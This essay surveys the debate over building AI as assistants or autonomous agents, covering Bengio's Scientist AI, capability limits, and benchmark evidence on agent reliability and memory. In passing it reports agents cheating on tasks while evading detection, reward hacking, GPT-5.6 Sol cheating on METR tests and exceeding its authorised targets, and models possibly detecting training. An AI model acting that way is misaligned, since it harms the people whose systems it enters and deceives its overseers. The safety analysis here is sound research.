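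Karpathy was cautious because a model writes code much faster than a person can check it. A change of ten thousand lines isn't much use to a programmer who still has to make sure it works. Good products therefore speed up the checking, for instance by showing deleted lines in red and new ones in green. He compared them to the Iron Man suit, which strengthens the person inside it but can also fly by itself, and he advised builders to make suits rather than robots for now.

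The slider is good evidence that one product can offer assistance and autonomy on the same models, but it doesn't show that people will choose assistance. Karpathy told builders to think about how to make their products more autonomous over time. To argue that the slider favours assistants, he would have to show that users keep it low even after agents become reliable, and his reason for keeping it low gets weaker as agents become more reliable.

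Several economists think that skewed incentives will lead firms to push AI too far towards autonomy. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that businesses, researchers and governments all put too much weight on machines that imitate people and too little on machines that let people do new things. He imagines an inventor who automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but no vaccines or aeroplanes, because most progress since then came from doing things that nobody could do before.

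Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo make a similar argument in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020). They note that tax systems often subsidise equipment while taxing wages, which can make automation profitable even when it saves little. They would prefer AI that creates new tasks for workers, such as software that makes individual teaching possible by showing teachers where each pupil is struggling. Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson later proposed equal tax rates on employing people and on owning equipment or algorithms, and more public funding for research on technology that complements workers.

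The economists are concerned with the demand for labour, which doesn't depend neatly on whether a tool is an assistant or an agent. A contract-reading assistant that lets one lawyer do the work of five may put four lawyers out of work. An agent that handles a clinic's billing overnight may give its nurses more time with patients. The economists would have to show that the tools which raise demand for workers are mostly the ones that leave decisions with them. This is plausible, since a firm can't easily do without the person who decides. They would also have to show that policy can change what firms buy. Equal taxes would make a nurse with an assistant somewhat cheaper relative to an agent. That could change a firm's choice where the two cost about the same, but not where the agent costs a hundredth as much and does the job nearly as well.

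## The argument for shaping the model instead of the product

Product builders choose among the models that developers offer them. If each new model improves both assistants and agents, and companies build whichever product is most profitable, someone who wants a different balance may have to change the model. Proponents of this view accept much of the case against product work but reject its conclusion, because developers also make choices when they train a model. Their argument depends on how much of an agent's tendency to act comes from training, which researchers already disagreed about in 2023, before agents worked well.

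### Where an agent's agency comes from

The best-known agent of 2023 was Auto-GPT, a program that prompted a language model to split a goal into steps and carry them out. It attracted a lot of attention but finished few difficult tasks. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Paul Christiano (2023) argued that progress on such agents was neutral for safety and perhaps good. At the time, he ran the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested models for dangerous abilities.

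An agent like Auto-GPT writes its plan in ordinary language, and each step is roughly what the model predicts a person would approve of. It can also reach a given level of usefulness with a weaker model. Christiano thought that hidden goals were more likely to develop in a large system trained end to end on its final results.

He also worried that if companies spent billions on models and only millions on harnesses, they could later make many easy improvements at once, when models were more dangerous. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents in 2023 would slow it by half a day later, and that a day of safety research would be worth about twice as much by then. On those figures the gain and the loss cancel out, so any safety advantage of readable agents would make the speed-up a net benefit. Even so, he strongly discouraged anyone from speeding up agents for the sake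 of safety.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who later co-wrote Forethought's essay on AI tools, made a similar argument. A system built on a language model could get its agency from imitating people in the training text, from fine-tuning that selects for task success, or from a harness that states a goal and asks for plans. He preferred the harness because people can read the plans and edit the goal, and he would have reserved fine-tuning for qualities such as honesty. He admitted that this approach might fail because of the bitter lesson, but hoped developers would accept some loss of efficiency to keep the parts readable.

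Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, expected developers to do the opposite. In his replies to Christiano, he predicted that the fastest way to working agents was to train them end to end on complicated tasks, and that the results would be hard to check. Christiano guessed that such training would add little, probably less than reinforcement learning from human feedback had. He expected more from tools and from chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. He predicted that even models trained end to end would reason in steps that people could at least superficially follow.

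Habryka's forecast about training has held up better. According to Reid and colleagues, much of agents' current skill comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Companies known for their products have started training models too. Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, worked with Fireworks to post-train the open-weight model Kimi K3 for long legal tasks, and improved the harness at the same time.

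Christiano's forecast about the form of agents has held up well. Agents still produce text step by step, call ordinary search engines and leave a log that a person can read. But the log may not show what produced the answer. Habryka predicted that written reasoning would become less faithful as models improved, and researchers still disagree about how far this has happened.

Christiano was too optimistic about reward hacking, the gaming of scores that Ought had warned about, at least for the agents that developers went on to build. In 2023 he thought agents might become as useful as people before anyone saw serious reward hacking. In September 2026, Yoshua Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described agents that had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks while trying to avoid detection. This doesn't refute Christiano's claim about agents assembled from readable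 steps, because developers mostly didn't rely on that method alone.

If much of a model's ability to act autonomously comes from training, a builder who wants only an assistant can limit what the model does with permissions and a sandbox, but she can't remove that ability.

### A predictor without goals

Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, wants developers to stop building agency into AI models. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Its main project is Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict the world without trying to change it.

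*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the original proposal for Scientist AI. It treats agency as a mixture of intelligence, goals and affordances, which are the actions open to a system. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but have no way to act on the world. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence and limit the goals and affordances.

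They blame ordinary training for unwanted goals. Pretraining on human text may teach a model to imitate people's drives, including the wish to survive. Reinforcement learning from human feedback favours flattery and could also favour deception.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement in more detail. An ordinary model trained on a thousand articles claiming that vitamin D prevents chest infections, for example, becomes more likely to repeat the claim. For Scientist AI, software would first rewrite each article as a record that a certain author made that claim on a certain date. It would reserve plain factual statements for direct measurements, proofs and hypotheses. "Vitamin D prevents chest infections" then becomes one hypothesis that might explain the articles, and it competes with others, such as that a supplement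 maker paid for them.

A neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate how probable a statement is, given all this evidence. For a statement y in context x, its estimate Q(y | x) should approach P(y | x, D), where D is the dataset and P starts from the system's probabilities before it saw any data. For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes statements that bear on the answer, for instance that the trials were too small. The Predictor estimates how likely each one is, the system averages over them, and the user can read them as an explanation.

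Training must not depend on what the Predictor's answers do in the world. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. The developers can't reward an answer because a user liked it, or keep the version whose forecasts did best after release. Records of a forecast's effects can enter the data for a later model. The Predictor can still forecast what an agent would do, or what would happen if someone published one of its forecasts, but training gives it no incentive to influence the result.

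Separate code, which people can audit, controls what happens to the answers. Before releasing one, it uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the chance of a specified harm compared with giving no answer, and it withholds the answer if the increase exceeds a limit. The increase is measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability of harm. Raising that probability from 1% to 2%, for example, increases the log-odds by about 0.7.

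The safety argument concerns harms that take many coordinated errors. To cause one, a Predictor would have to underestimate the danger again and again, in ways that fit together. Very few of the possible Predictors would do this by accident, and training doesn't reward it. The main theorem has a simple form:

Probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous at any given level of training error, before training has favoured any of them. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. As an invented example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. The guarantee is only as strong as the reasons Bengio and colleagues give for thinking that R is tiny and C small.

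The theorem covers only goals that arise inside the Predictor. It excludes misuse, honest mistakes and any agent that someone builds on top. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues had already acknowledged that a person could turn the system into an agent by asking it how to reach a goal and reporting the result of each action. The same kind of loop turns a literature-review assistant into a research agent, so Scientist AI wouldn't stop the same capability from serving both assistants and agents. It would put the agency in the harness, the software around the model, where Christiano and Cotton-Barratt wanted it. An agent built on this model wouldn't start with training in how to act, which might make it worse than today's agents, but nobody has tested by how much.

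LawZero has so far published more argument than evidence. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the step that rewrites the data but gives no finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, mentions experiments to test its assumptions and says LawZero is working on extensions that act. LawZero's research page lists an experiment in which researchers disturbed the internal activity of existing models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, during one sentence. The models could easily identify the sentence. One model could to some extent distinguish a disturbance that developers use in training from one that they sometimes add later. A model might therefore be able to detect that it is in training, which would matter for safety tests, but the experiment didn't test the Scientist AI design.

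Funding for this work has arrived faster than results. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources, and called them essential for training core components at scale. In September the Canadian and German governments gave LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that LawZero, then with about forty staff, wants to start with a guardrail for other companies' models and may build a complete model later. Its first product will therefore probably not be an assistant. The guardrail would check an agent's proposed actions and block dangerous ones, which could make agents safer and also easier to sell. Patriquin notes that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by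 AI, and a trustworthy check would give them one less reason to refuse.

### Limits on what a model can do

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would let developers choose their training method but restrict the systems they build. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he describes AGI, usually short for artificial general intelligence, as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that nobody should build a system with high levels of all three. He wants developers to build tools such as self-driving cars, which act alone but only on roads, and chatbots, which can discuss most subjects but leave action to the user. He proposes capping training compute at 10^27 operations and imposing strict legal liability for systems that combine all three properties.

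Aguirre's scheme would allow an assistant that is general and intelligent but has little autonomy. But a programmer can add some autonomy by running the model in a loop, while hardly anyone can add generality or intelligence. The scheme therefore works only if autonomy depends on skills that a developer can leave out of the model, or if the law covers whoever writes the loop. Liability might cover them, because it can apply to the finished product as well as to the model.

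A short work-in-progress note from Forethought focuses on particular abilities instead. Several people have proposed that an international project carry out all frontier AI development, but this would hold back helpful abilities along with dangerous ones. Under the note's proposal, the project's monopoly would cover only very large training runs aimed at certain abilities. The main one is automating AI research, including chip design, because progress might then become too fast for anyone to manage. The monopoly would also cover other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens.

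Meanwhile, governments would pay for AI that helps people forecast, analyse policy, negotiate, think through ethical problems and learn quickly. They could offer grants and prizes, or promise to buy systems that reach a set standard. The hope is that these systems will be far better than people at these tasks, as programs already are at chess, before more general or more dangerous ones arrive.

Forethought thinks the restrictions would be enforceable because only a handful of companies could afford such large training runs. Inspectors could audit a model's abilities during training or work inside the company. The law wouldn't need to list every forbidden ability, just as laws against financial fraud don't define every form of fraud.

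The proposal is weaker on where to draw the line, as a commenter on the note pointed out. An ordinary coding assistant and an automated AI researcher both need a model that can write and debug software, so a strict rule would take a popular tool away from programmers, while a loose one would let companies approach automated research in small steps. Chess is also a poor guide to forecasting or policy advice. A chess program only needs to know chess, whereas a good forecaster draws on politics, economics and science, and a model with that knowledge could be useful for many other tasks.

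### Models trained to work with people

A developer could also leave general ability alone and train the model to be a better partner, for instance by teaching it to ask a question at the right moment. Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati founded, said at its launch in February 2025 that it wanted to build systems that work with people, instead of focusing only on full autonomy. Its first product, Tinker, announced that October, lets customers fine-tune open-weight models. Customers can use it to train a patient tutor or an unattended agent, so Tinker doesn't favour either.

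Humans&, whose founders came from companies including Anthropic, xAI and Google, raised $480 million in January 2026 to build AI that helps people work together. The methods it planned to develop included reinforcement learning on long tasks, which developers also use to train agents.

These plans show that investors will fund the idea, but not that the training works. To show that the training works, a laboratory would need to replace an ordinary model with its own, of similar general capability, and find that people working with the model's help gained more from the change than an autonomous agent did.

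This kind of training is also slow, because a person, or a convincing simulation of one, has to judge whether a question came at a useful time. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer training tasks that a computer can check.

### Cost, competition and retraining

Retraining an existing open-weight model can be fairly cheap. According to Thomson Reuters' *Thomson Technical Report*, the publisher adapted two Qwen models in three months, with at most three dozen engineers and scientists and 368 of Nvidia's B200 chips. A page from the Thomson Reuters–Imperial project lists the chip cost of the final training run as below $450,000, excluding salaries, data and earlier experiments. In the project's own tests, the result performed close to leading models overall. In blind comparisons covering more than 3,000 rated conversations, experts preferred it to five outside systems.

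That training also improved abilities that the team hadn't targeted, which suggests that gains are hard to confine. The exception was coding, which got slightly worse and ended clearly below the level of the best models. A model that is strong in professional work and weaker at programming is roughly what Forethought would like to permit. But the team didn't set out to produce one, and the company lists the weakness as a limitation, which suggests that it would rather the model had no such gap.

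Scientist AI would cost more than this kind of adaptation because it needs newly prepared data and a different training objective. It is also uncertain whether it could compete. LawZero claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but that claim is about whether predictions are correct and honest, and a customer who wants a flight booked also needs a system that acts well. Bengio and colleagues accept that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous systems, and they see global coordination as the only solution. They hope that a safe way to get many of AI's benefits would make it easier for governments to agree.

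In the 2023 discussion, Christiano suggested a compromise in which an overseer would judge each proposed action, perhaps after reading a justification, and the model's training reward would depend on that judgement instead of the action's outcome. He thought this was about as safe as training a model to imitate people and much more likely to be competitive. Bengio's rules would probably exclude it, because the model could still learn to please the overseer.

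Another commenter thought Christiano was too pessimistic about banning advanced reinforcement learning, noting that rich countries already restrict immigration at a large economic cost and that few countries have nuclear weapons although many could gain from them. Christiano was also optimistic about coordination, and thought preventing the spread of dangerous AI might not be much harder than preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. But he still counted that as strong global coordination, which a single developer can't achieve.

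A model's limits would also have to withstand retraining by other companies. Harvey's project shows that a company can train somebody else's open-weight model for longer tasks. But that model, Kimi K3, wasn't designed to be a poor agent, so the project doesn't show how well a deliberate limit would resist retraining. Researchers could test this by training a model without some of the skills that agents need and measuring how much it costs an outsider to restore them.

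Caps on computing power would restrict little of this work. By a rough calculation, even if all 368 of Thomson Reuters' chips had run at full speed for three months, they would have performed fewer than 10^25 operations, less than 1% of Aguirre's cap. A regulator could count the computing used to train the original model too, but anyone who downloads a compliant model can still add a great deal of training before reaching the cap. Forethought lists fine-tuning by outsiders among the main risks of its plan.

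A developer can prevent most of this by keeping the parameters private and deciding who may fine-tune the model. But a developer with that much control could also restrict agents built on an ordinary model.

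## Whether autonomous work needs more than general reasoning

All three positions assume something about how closely the ability to work alone follows general reasoning ability. If agents need something more than reasoning, a model developer could leave it out of training, or a product builder could leave it out of a product.

Researchers can look for an ability separate from general reasoning by running many models on many tests and checking whether the tests of autonomous work rank the models differently from the other tests. They can also predict agents' scores from general scores and study the prediction errors, or keep the model fixed and change the software around it.

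### One ability or several

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research institute Epoch AI, makes the first kind of comparison. Its data form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, or standard test. Principal component analysis combines the columns into weighted sums, called components. The first component captures as much of the variation between models as possible, and each later one captures as much as it can of what remains. If the models that do well at science questions also do well at programming and maths, a single component can summarise all three.

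Epoch AI kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in missing scores with estimates from similar models. The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 for the hardest maths problems to 0.30 for a set of advanced science questions, so it seems to reflect general capability.

Epoch AI tested whether the other components were meaningful by comparing them with components of random data in a table of the same shape. Only the second came close to standing out. It gave positive weights to benchmarks in which a model does office work, operates a computer or plays a factory-building game, and negative weights to benchmarks of video understanding and the hardest maths. This pattern might reflect a separate ability for autonomous work. But the five models that scored highest on this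 component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. The component may therefore reflect Anthropic's decision to concentrate on agents that write code, in which case it is weak evidence that acting and reasoning are naturally distinct.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominance of the first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each separately. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, although that training might also improve other abilities. A better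 test would use a benchmark for something unusual that no developer had trained for, but outsiders don't know what developers have trained for.

A developer could train a better adviser without also training a better agent in a contingent world, but not in a deep one. The developer would have to pay to train each ability separately.

Epoch AI also compared benchmarks in pairs. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks rank the models in exactly the same order. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The categories were maths, coding, reasoning and "other", so the comparison doesn't isolate autonomous work.

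These correlations are high partly because the models come from different years. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two the same way because the later model was trained with far more computing power and better methods. Similarly, height and vocabulary correlate among children aged four to sixteen because both increase with age, but they hardly correlate within one school class. To learn whether autonomy is separate from general reasoning, researchers need many models of about the same age, tested on the same tasks, and the data include few of these.

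Epoch AI's index combines its benchmarks into one number per model. In 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI refitted the index with four abilities per model: solving unfamiliar puzzles, scientific knowledge, answering older question sets, and agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out itself). This version was much better than a single number at predicting scores that the researchers had held back. Some of that improvement may come from including people in the data, since they beat models at the puzzles and lose to them on scientific recall.

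The agentic ability in this version is also not very stable. Only 6% of the table had scores, so the researchers added assumptions, for example that an expert is at least as good as an average person at everything. Without these assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of abilities. With them, four runs in ten still gave different agentic ratings to the human groups and eighteen older or smaller models. The data are compatible with a separate agentic ability but too sparse to establish one. Even if it exists, models can improve at it and everything else together, as the leading models have.

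The ADeLe Team, the group behind a rival way of evaluating models, has pointed out that all these methods can find an ability only if models differ in it. If no current model could keep a project going for a month, for example, that ability wouldn't appear as a component, even if it were the main thing agents lacked. The ADeLe Team instead defines 18 abilities in advance and rates how much of each a task demands. One of the 18 is volume, the time a task would take a person, and it was very predictive. So length may make a task harder in its own right. But the group tested models from early 2025 and before on benchmark questions, which are quite different from the work agents do.

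### Predicting agents' scores from general scores

In practice, a general score predicts a good deal about an agent. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) backtested several forecasting methods on 38 models. One general measure was a first principal component like Epoch AI's. Another was a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people pick the better of two models' answers. The typical error (root mean square) was 7 points out of 100 with the component and 8 with the rating, compared with 15 for a forecast from the release date alone. The benchmarks consisted mostly of questions, so the backtest supports the method but doesn't show that it works for agents.

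Pimpale and colleagues also studied agents that fix software bugs, attack computer systems in security exercises and do machine-learning research. They ran 17 models on the first two tasks in one simple harness, which gave each model a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. On SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark, they forecast that the best models would reach 54% by January 2026 in the simple harness and 87% in the best public harnesses.

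When Pimpale and colleagues wrote, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in their harness and 62.2% in the best public harness known to use it. They forecast that agents would reach 90% around March 2026 with the best harnesses but only in January 2028 with the simple one. On their forecast, a good harness therefore helps as much as nearly two years of progress in models. That is probably an overestimate for agents in general, because the best harnesses often contain instructions written for that benchmark and use more computing power. The forecast also didn't account for models trained to reason at length, and other research has found that elaborate harnesses help stronger models less.

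*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind Epoch AI's index, goes further and predicts how long a task an agent can handle. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a model's expected score as

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, α sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They fitted this to 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

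Ho and colleagues compared C with time horizons measured by METR, a non-profit that tests what agents can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% horizon as the time a human expert takes on tasks that METR predicts the agent has a 50% chance of completing. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. C explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, which also tests agents, predicted the horizons worse than guessing the average would have, though the comparison covered few models. If agency were a strong separate ability, scores on one test of agents should predict scores on another.

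The 85% figure has the same weakness as the correlations, since the models span several years. Predictions for recent models are a harder test. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* (2026) used a general capability index that Anthropic reports to predict a 50% horizon of 33.8 hours for Claude Mythos Preview as launched. METR's estimate for an early version of that model is about 17 hours, with a range from 8.5 to 55. The prediction falls inside that range, but the range is wide enough to include many less accurate predictions.

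### Many steps in a row

Agents may simply need to be right more often than assistants. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step fails independently, and any error ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the task about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). At 99.9% per step, it finishes about 90% of the time. Someone who asks a model one question would hardly notice the difference between 99% and 99.9%.

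If each of an agent's steps succeeds with probability p, the agent has an even chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/(1 − p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%, so cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the agent do tasks ten times as long. On this account, autonomy takes no special ability, because a model that reasons better makes fewer errors per step and can complete longer tasks.

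An agent can get the same benefit by repairing its errors. If it notices and fixes nine out of ten, a 1% error rate per step does as little damage as a 0.1% rate, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use. A person can also catch errors at a review point.

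Real agents don't fail as independently as the arithmetic assumes. METR reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its errors had been purely random, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of them. Some tasks apparently contain a step that the model can't do however often it tries, and doing the other steps reliably doesn't make up for that.

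The 80% horizon, the task length at which METR predicts four successes in five, supports the same conclusion. If every step carried the same independent risk of failure, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but the actual gap is larger. The following figures come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copied them from METR's data file on 6 October 2026, and the ratios are calculated from them.

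| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

A company that wants to hand over work unattended and can tolerate one failure in five should expect most of these models to handle tasks of about an hour, not a full working day. The 80% horizons have grown about as fast as the 50% horizons, which suggests that the ratio between them isn't shrinking.

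The numbers are rough, though. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the range for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 61 hours. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A member of METR's team writes in METR (2026) that the 80% horizon isn't fully independent of the 50% horizon, because METR reads both off one curve with two parameters. A model that improves on the hardest tasks can even appear to get worse at the 80% level. The same author says that some work, where errors are serious and hard to detect, needs success rates of 98% or more. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 very different tasks of each length, with almost no faulty ones.

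Time horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found them similar for software and maths but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models were poor at interpreting images. Those results date from before 2026, and computer use has since improved. Still, an agent can fail because of weaknesses that have little to do with reasoning.

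### Reliability that lags behind accuracy

The best evidence that autonomous work needs more than general reasoning comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, where an agent might issue a refund or change a booking. The paper used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because of errors in the answer key.

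They ran every task five times under the same conditions. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail in a fifth of cases, changed the format of data and asked each agent how confident it was. From the results they calculated twelve measures, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

Overall reliability, which leaves out safety, improved only a little over two years, while accuracy rose rapidly. It rose moderately in customer service and barely at all on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their success rate better. But they were hardly more consistent from run to run, and larger models were often less consistent than small ones, perhaps because they know more ways to approach a problem. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many still did worse when a request was simply rephrased.

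This doesn't necessarily contradict METR's explanation for the growth in horizons, because the two groups mean different things by reliability. METR counts successes, while Rabanser and colleagues separate reliability from success and score an agent's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, as does one that always fails. An agent that succeeds in three runs out of five scores 0.04, and success rates of 10% and 90% both score 0.64. A model that goes from always failing to often succeeding on many tasks can therefore become far more useful without becoming more consistent in this sense.

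Autonomous work needs predictability as well as general reasoning. Rabanser and colleagues note that people may put up with unpredictable failures on one task in ten from an assistant, but not from a system that works alone. Their results suggest that better reasoning doesn't automatically make agents more predictable, whereas abilities that developers probably trained for deliberately, such as calibration and following rules, did improve. That fits Epoch AI's contingent world better than its deep one. The evidence is limited because they used one harness per benchmark and a language model to judge safety violations. A different harness, such as one that ran each task three times and compared the results, might have produced a more consistent agent from the same model.

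### Memory

An agent that works for hours has to keep track of what it has tried. When someone works with an assistant, the person does much of this. For example, a medical researcher remembers that she has already rejected a trial, and why.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much memory can matter. The benchmark consists of small puzzle games without instructions, in which a system has to discover the rules and the goal by making moves. Scores depend on how few moves it needs compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew past 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on one setting that keeps past reasoning and another,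 called compaction, that replaces a long history with a summary. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested the model in two harnesses and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and uses compaction.

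The model's best score in each harness came at a different reasoning setting. At the maximum setting, it scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter harness. At the "high" setting, it scored 54.8% and 99.9%. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best Standard result. In these games, preserving the history raised scores more than extra reasoning at each move did.

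The harness therefore accounts for a difference of 36 to 45 points at those two higher settings, with the same model. The model matters at least as much. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives a like-for-like comparison between generations, both in the standard harness, in which GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8% and Astra scores 62.7%, a gain of 55 points. The two contributions are hard to separate because OpenAI trains its models to reason privately and to use that reasoning on the next step, and the standard harness removes it. Adding the same memory to a model without that training might help much less.

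Harnesses don't always make this much difference. When METR moved its tests to a new software system, it ran three models on the same tasks in both the old and new systems (METR, 2026). The 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 was 116 minutes in the old system and 119 in the new one, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57. Two competent harnesses can give nearly the same results, and the large gaps appear when one of them lacks something the model needs.

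A builder could use this to keep a product from working well on its own, for example by discarding the model's reasoning between requests. But that would also make an assistant worse at any conversation longer than a few turns. Outside developers could still build products that work well on their own, because OpenAI offers them both settings through its API.

Better models can also build some of the missing parts themselves. In another experiment, ARC Prize gave Astra a sandbox where it could run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where the patrols would go, and used a fourth to check those predictions against what happened. Most of these programs would normally count as part of the harness. If models routinely write such tools, leaving them out of a product will limit agents less, unless the builder also prevents agents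 from running code.

### Knowing when to stop

An agent also has to recognise when a job is finished, when it is impossible and when the next step would exceed its authority. With an assistant, the user makes these judgements, often without noticing.

Models have improved unevenly at the skills autonomous work may need beyond general reasoning. Rabanser and colleagues tested whether an agent's stated confidence separated the tasks it had solved from the ones it had failed. Newer models were generally better at this in customer service, but not on GAIA, where some of the latest were worse. Gemini models and many Claude models also took many more actions on the hardest GAIA tasks, which raises the cost and makes it harder to predict.

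Persistence becomes dangerous when an agent has only illegitimate ways left to finish a task. METR could not reliably measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on the test tasks. Metavert reports that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The last estimate is the highest because it includes the model's ability to cheat, which most buyers would not want it to use.

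After its models attacked outside systems in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of a released product, did so 48% of the time, and OpenAI reports 0% for GPT-6 Astra. If the result holds up, training greatly reduced this behaviour within one generation. But OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already knew about, so a score of 0% doesn't show how the model behaves in other kinds of situations where it could exceed its authorisation.

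A harness can stop an agent more crudely, by limiting the length of its run. Pimpale and colleagues ended each run after 50 messages or two million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Such a limit bounds the damage and the bill, but it doesn't detect whether a job is finished or hopeless.

### What comes with the model and what the product adds

Training supplies most of what makes an agent work: accuracy at each step, recovery from mistakes, calibrated confidence and restraint. An assistant built on the same model gets these too. The product supplies memory storage, tools, retries and limits on run length, all of which are easy to add. Neither training nor the product yet provides good consistency from run to run.

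None of this looks like a separate capacity for agency that a developer could leave out. A developer could still train less for persistence on long tasks and more for something else. The Claude component suggests that Anthropic did the opposite.

A person using an assistant already remembers what happened, notices some of the errors and decides when to stop. Training a model to do these things better gives an autonomous agent abilities it lacked, but part of the improvement is redundant for the user. If only these abilities improved, agents would probably benefit more than assistants from each new model. How far other improvements offset this depends on which abilities the user lacks.

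## Abilities that help a person more than they help an agent

If a developer taught a model to explain statistics at whatever level its reader could follow, a medical researcher reviewing vitamin D trials would notice the improvement at once. An agent doing the same review overnight would not use the ability, because it would have nobody to explain the statistics to. If enough abilities were like this one, a developer could improve assistants much more than agents while building both on the same model.

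One way to find such abilities is to ask how much a system with no human in it would lose without the ability, and how much an assisted person would lose. If the system would lose nothing, the asymmetry in favour of people is full. If it would lose something, but less than the person would, the asymmetry is partial. The ratings below are judgements, not measurements.

| Ability | Loss to a system with no human in it | Loss to an assisted person |
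|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | Moderate | Large |
| Explanations a person can check | Moderate | Large |
| A model of what the user knows | Small | Large |
| Asking good questions | Small | Large |
| Teaching | Almost none | Large, if the person wants to learn |
| Resisting flattery | Moderate | Large |
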